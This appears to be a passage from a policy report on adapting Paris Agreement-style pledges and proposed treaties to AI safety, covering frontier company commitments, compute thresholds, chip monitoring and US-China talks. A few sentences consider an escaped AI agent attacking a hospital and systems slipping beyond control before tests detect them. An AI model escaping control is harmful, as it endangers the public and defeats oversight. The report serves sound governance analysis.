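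| Protecting infrastructure | Mostly local, but weakest-link where systems are connected | Operators and neighbouring countries | Cost |
| Crisis response | Plans that must fit together | Organisations able to stop or contain the harm | Untested plans and empty promises |

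## Where could Paris-style pledges apply to AI?

Pledges modelled on the Paris Agreement would best suit work that any country can do, such as helping to test AI systems in more languages, reporting accidents or patching its hospitals' computers faster. Most people who propose an AI version of the agreement also have frontier systems in mind. They borrow different parts of climate policy, which includes governments' pledges, a yearly conference and the IPCC's shared account of the science.

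### What each proposal borrows

In Pearls and Irritations, the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio proposes an "AI Paris Agreement" in which governments, as under the climate agreement, would make voluntary commitments and update them regularly under pressure from one another. She would add common definitions of frontier models, compulsory incident reports, protection of model weights, and independent tests of any system that could endanger computer networks, biological safety, infrastructure or military decisions. Technical bodies would help revise the rules as AI changed, and political bodies could impose consequences on anyone who ignored a commitment.

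Most of these additions are duties rather than pledges. Palacio takes them from agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, in which inspections make up for a lack of trust. Compulsory tests and penalties would burden governments much more than the Paris Agreement does, so the wide membership of the Paris Agreement is a poor guide to how many countries would join her proposed agreement.

*Towards a Global AI Governance Framework Through Lessons from the Paris Agreement* starts from the problem that imposing goals on governments does not attract more of them, while letting them set goals freely does not produce results. It proposes a Paris-like agreement with separate layers for different domains, introduced in phases, with technical help for developing countries. Such a structure could combine pledges on shared testing with stricter rules for frontier developers.

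*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the climate conferences. Governments held the first in 1995, before scientists had reached a strong consensus, and agreed on the Kyoto Protocol two years later, but didn't reach the Paris Agreement until 2015. Perlo wanted the next AI summit to begin talks on binding rules without waiting for experts to agree about the danger, so that a draft would be ready if the danger became concrete. He also notes that Kyoto's exemption for China turned American politicians against it, which suggests that an AI agreement should cover both countries from the start. But he accepts that AI involves a fiercer security rivalry than climate change, and that only a few countries control the most advanced computing power.

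Harvard International Review reports that most experts who compare AI and climate change would rather copy the IPCC than the climate treaties. It says a broad agreement would still have some value as a sign that rivals can cooperate.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) find that the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in 2023, still rely on each host's agenda and an improvised secretariat. They recommend a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas, additional technical meetings and two tracks of participation, so that the summits can keep growing without neglecting frontier AI. Two tracks would let the summits separate work that any country can do from precautions that only a few can take.

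Conferences and scientific panels are easier to borrow than pledges because their usefulness doesn't depend on adding up national contributions. Scientists can assess a danger however it arises, and governments can use a conference to negotiate any kind of rule, including a ban. AI already has conferences in the summits and the UN's Global Dialogue, and scientific assessments through the UN's scientific panel and the International AI Safety Report. Companies and governments have also made many promises about AI, but there is no system of national pledges.

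### The promises so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a system if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", to consider tests by outsiders.

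Many companies met the deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Emirati company G42 among those that released frameworks around the time of the Paris summit. By March 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all among the twenty signatories. Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, had signed but was not among the twelve. Moonshot and Alibaba, which also have systems near the frontier, had not signed.

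As with the Paris Agreement, it was easier to publish a document than to make it demanding. Each company chose its own thresholds and could change them later. The commitments named no outside body to judge whether the thresholds were strict enough or had been crossed. The promise to stop matters most, and these gaps make it the hardest to check.

Governments promised less at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed the declaration, including the United States, which had refused to sign the previous year's statement, and China. They called for secure and trustworthy AI, said it remained important to understand AI's security aspects, and welcomed industry's voluntary measures. The declaration also describes some voluntary initiatives,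 including one to pool research capacity, but it contains no concrete commitments, so reviewers have nothing to measure. The summit also did not start the talks on binding rules that Perlo wanted.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has far fewer signatories, but they matter more to frontier AI development. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but no one can enforce it in court.

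The accord improves on the Seoul commitments by adding an outside auditor, who can compare what a company does with what it promised. But an audit can show that a company follows its own procedures without showing that those procedures are strict enough. The accord also covers no Chinese developers, so its signatories may still worry about falling behind them.

### When a promise depends on a rival

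Anthropic's record shows how worry about competitors can weaken a promise. In 2023 the company adopted a policy of pausing development if its safeguards fell behind its systems' abilities. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

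The new condition makes commercial sense because a developer with a long lead can pause without losing first place. But it also means the promise doesn't apply when the race is close, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. The leading developers are now only months apart, so the condition may rarely be met.

Seven months later, a rival's example had the opposite effect. In an essay of 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. However, Altman has so far only promised this, and hosting evaluators is a much smaller burden for a company than a pause.

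A company may make a conditional promise when it would refuse an unconditional one. In an invented example, two developers are each considering a three-month pause. Each pause costs the developer making it $4 billion in delayed sales and reduces the danger by an amount worth $3 billion to each of the two. A developer that pauses alone also loses $10 billion of business to the other.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
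|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | Gains $2 billion | Loses $11 billion |
| Developer continues | Gains $13 billion | No change |

Each company does better by continuing, whatever the other does, so neither pauses, although both would gain from a joint pause. A company that promises unconditionally to pause, and does so, may lose $11 billion. If it instead promises to pause only while its rival does, and can see at once whether the rival is pausing, the worst outcome for it is no change. The rival then has to choose between a joint pause, worth $2 billion to it, and no pause, so it should choose the joint pause. But if neither company will make the first offer, both will continue.

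### A national pledge for the parts that add up

A country doesn't fall behind other countries in AI when it hires more evaluators or patches the software that runs its waterworks, so it can pledge to do these things unconditionally. The example below is for an invented country with 20 million people, several languages and no frontier developer, and all its targets are due in two years.

| Item | Measure and target | Reporting interval | Reviewer | Likely way of gaming it |
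|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funded evaluation staff | Full-time staff who test AI systems, with funding secured for three years: from 5 to 25 | Yearly | National audit office | Giving existing officials new job titles |
| Languages tested | Languages with at least 500 test prompts that fluent speakers have checked: from 1 to 6 | Every six months | Another country's institute, with its own fluent speakers | Using unchecked machine translation |
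| Incidents reported | Share of serious incidents sent to an international registry within 30 days: from 30 to 80 per cent | Every three months | The registry's staff | Defining "serious" narrowly |
| Time taken to patch critical systems | Share of systems patched within 14 days of a patch's release: from 50 to 95 per cent | Every three months | Independent security testers | Removing slow systems from the critical list |

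**Evaluation staff** are easy to count, but a large team may produce little, so the audit office should check samples of the team's work as well as payrolls. Twenty more evaluators at $150,000 each would cost $3 million a year, which many governments could afford. Poorer countries could promise some posts unconditionally and the rest only if other countries pay for them, as they can in climate pledges.

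**Language testing** needs more coordination than emissions cuts do. Ten countries that each pledge to test five new languages could cover 50 in total, but they will cover 12 at most if they all choose from the same twelve widely spoken languages. Before governments settle their pledges, a shared register should show which languages others have chosen. Reviewers also need to see the prompts, but countries should keep some of them unpublished so that the tests stay useful.

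A simple count is a poor target for **incident reporting**, because a country could reach 100 reports by submitting trivial errors. The pledge therefore uses the share of serious incidents that are reported, although nobody knows how many serious incidents occur.

Reviewers can estimate the total number of incidents by comparing two lists, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the government has reported 60 incidents, and journalists and insurers have separately found 40, of which 24 are also on the government's list. The government has then caught 60 per cent of those 40. If it caught the same share of all incidents, the total is about 100. The estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If both mostly contain large, well-publicised accidents, they will overlap more than independent lists would, and the government's reporting will look more complete than it is.

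**Patching time** is easy to misstate with an average. If a country patches 60 of its 100 critical systems in 3 days and the other 40 in 200 days, the median is 3 days. The share patched within 14 days is 60 per cent, which shows that many systems were patched late. The government should agree the list of critical systems with the reviewer beforehand and measure the time from when the supplier releases the patch, not from when an official learns of it.

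The reviewers should judge each item separately because AI safety has no common unit for trading a missed patching target against an extra language. Frequent reports are practical because the data come from payrolls, registries and computer scans. The experiments on pledge and review suggest that publishing results would matter more than publishing targets.

### What frontier developers and their governments would need

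Three equally advanced developers might promise to stop when their systems score 60, 70 and 90 on a test of dangerous abilities. The world would still face systems that score up to 90, even if the most cautious developer lowered its limit to 50. A common limit of 70 would reduce the danger, although only the developer with the limit of 90 would have to become more cautious. Minimum duties therefore need to apply to every frontier developer, however ambitious the others' pledges are.

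Developers' duties could include guarding model weights, isolating agents during tests, reporting serious incidents within days, and admitting outside evaluators before using a new system internally. Their home governments would need to give evaluators a legal right of access and be able to halt a project. Developers can carry out most of these duties whatever their rivals do. But a developer will probably accept a duty that delays its progress by months only if its closest rivals accept it too.

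Governments would have to decide how many rivals must agree before such a duty takes effect. If each of five developers has an independent 90 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that all five accept is 59 per cent. The chance that the leading three accept is 73 per cent, but if the duty binds only them, the other two may catch up. The Paris Agreement took effect once 55 parties with 55 per cent of emissions had joined. A frontier agreement would do better to name the developers whose participation is essential and update the list as others catch up.

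Conditional commitments also need verification. In the example of the joint pause, a developer that secretly carried on would gain $13 billion instead of $2 billion. Suppose it would gain nothing if caught early, because its rival would resume too. Cheating would then pay on average unless the chance of being caught was above 85 per cent. With a $20 billion fine, inspectors would need to catch only a third of cheats. Governments can therefore accept weaker inspections if they can impose heavy penalties, but they may be reluctant to fine their own leading companies.

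### Two proposed treaties

Two proposed treaties combine common duties with verification. The treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would let frontier development continue under supervision. The one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop it, possibly for decades. Superintelligence here means AI that is much better than people at every mental task.

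Under both treaties, whether a project is controlled depends on its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Training compute is a rough guide to a system's ability, and it is hard to hide because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips.

| | Conditional safety treaty | Agreement to postpone superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Allowed, with audits above a threshold | Banned above 10²⁴ operations, and only with approval above 10²² |
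| Reason for a pause | Safety institutes find that a model's risk is unacceptable | The ban applies until the dangers are under control |
| Main decision-makers | A network of AI safety institutes | A council that the United States and China lead |
| Research | No general ban | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
| Chips | Sales reports, checks on cloud customers, inspections | Monitoring of any group larger than 16 H100 equivalents |

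Under the conditional treaty, safety institutes would set the threshold and examine the inner workings of models above it several times during development. Accredited private auditors could check each developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would ideally cover military systems too.

This arrangement depends on good tests, which do not yet exist. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to make tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the British institute's warning that tests cannot certify a system as safe. Suppose developers train ten new systems a year, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody stops it. The chance of at least one catastrophe from a year's systems is then 9.6 per cent. If tests catch 70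 per cent of the dangerous systems in time, the risk falls to 3 per cent. Tests would have to catch 97 per cent to bring it down to 0.3 per cent.

Scher and colleagues would avoid relying on such tests. They argue for a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and once one exists, governments must control its use as well as its training. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow, and training an open-weight model from OpenAI took about five times as many. Developers could not train new systems on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones.

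The limit of 16 chips is meant to prevent secret training. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, at which point the developer would need approval. The same chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which training is banned.

Better training methods would weaken these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a system to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match a system that now needs 10²⁴. They therefore want to restrict some research, although they say this is normally a bad idea. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence.

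Critics can object that the agreement would give up useful AI and hand governments dangerous powers over research and computing. Scher and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks, and add that it would end the American lead and might leak secrets to inspectors. But they argue that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous and could leave the technology in the hands of a few people. If tests can reliably detect dangerous systems before anyone loses control of them, the conditional treaty would bring most of the safety with far smaller drawbacks. Otherwise, only the ban would prevent a disaster, provided that governments could find hidden projects.

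The two groups agree that any treaty must include the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but did not enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up. Scholefield and colleagues discuss using trade to bring in other countries. In one scheme they review, members would restrict trade in AI products with countries that did not meet common standards, much as members of the Montreal Protocol put pressure on outsiders.

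### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have begun to talk, but they are still far from either treaty. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they had held their first AI dialogue by late September 2026. Days later they announced further talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Their official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, but the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and China calls them the "AI Dialogue".

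On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for more coordination against AI risks and said AI must always remain under human control, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. On his return, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". As WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes, nobody has said what these will contain, when the two sides will negotiate them or how they will apply.

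Bessent also reported an agreement that people should take part in any decision to launch a major military operation, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. But no written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough, and have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

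The incident channel is the most practical of these steps because each side can use it without trusting the other's promises. If an escaped agent attacked a Chinese hospital from American servers, a quick call could help stop the attack and keep the two governments from mistaking it for a deliberate one. The channel would do less to prevent the escape. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up.

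The contest over chips makes verification harder. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Both proposed treaties require governments to know where large groups of chips are. As long as the United States tries to deny China chips, China has a reason to hide the ones it has obtained.

Wider cooperation is also splitting into rival groups. The Standard's *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'* describes a Chinese-led organisation with 37 members and an American-led declaration on supply chains with 26 signatories, with Kazakhstan in both. Either group could collect national pledges on testing or patching, but neither could set rules for all the leading developers. Washington may also resist any new institution a pledge system needs. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that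 American officials planned to urge other G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies.

### A first step or false assurance?

Since neither treaty is likely soon, supporters of pledges can argue that an imperfect promise is better than none. Wildeford, who sees merit in both sides of this debate, compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and governments later based regulations on them. AI companies can likewise find out which precautions work before legislators make them compulsory, which should help avoid clumsy rules. Courts can also use common practice to judge whether a company has been negligent, so a voluntary precaution may gain some legal force even without a new law.

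In September 2025, California passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, much as the Seoul signatories had promised. Developers may still rewrite their frameworks if they publish and justify the change, so the law is stricter about openness than about the level of risk. International agreements can grow in stages. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building, and moving towards a halt as political support increases.

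The argument against pledges is that they may reassure people while the danger grows. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and withdrew the promise in 2025. He also doubts that AI will allow the slow learning from disasters that made other industries safer. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but nobody could write better rules after a disaster that killed everyone. Governments may also do little to expose broken promises. Harvard International Review notes that states may hesitate to punish others for missing climate pledges, because this would draw attention to their own failures.

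The two sides disagree mainly about how pledges affect the chance of binding rules. Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 10 per cent without any rules and 4 per cent with binding ones, and governments have a 40 per cent chance of adopting binding rules in time. The overall risk is then 7.6 per cent. Suppose also that pledges reduce the risk from 10 to 9 per cent if binding rules are not adopted. If pledges also persuade governments that laws are unnecessary, and so reduce the chance of binding rules to 20 per cent, the overall risk rises to 8 per cent. If they instead make laws easier to adopt, and raise that chance to 60 per cent, the overall risk falls to 6 per cent.

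Governments can design pledges to make them more likely to lead to legislation. They could give a frontier AI pledge an end date, publish an independent reviewer's findings, and draft the replacement law before the pledge expires. Without an end date, a developer could renew a weak pledge each year and cite it as a reason not to legislate.
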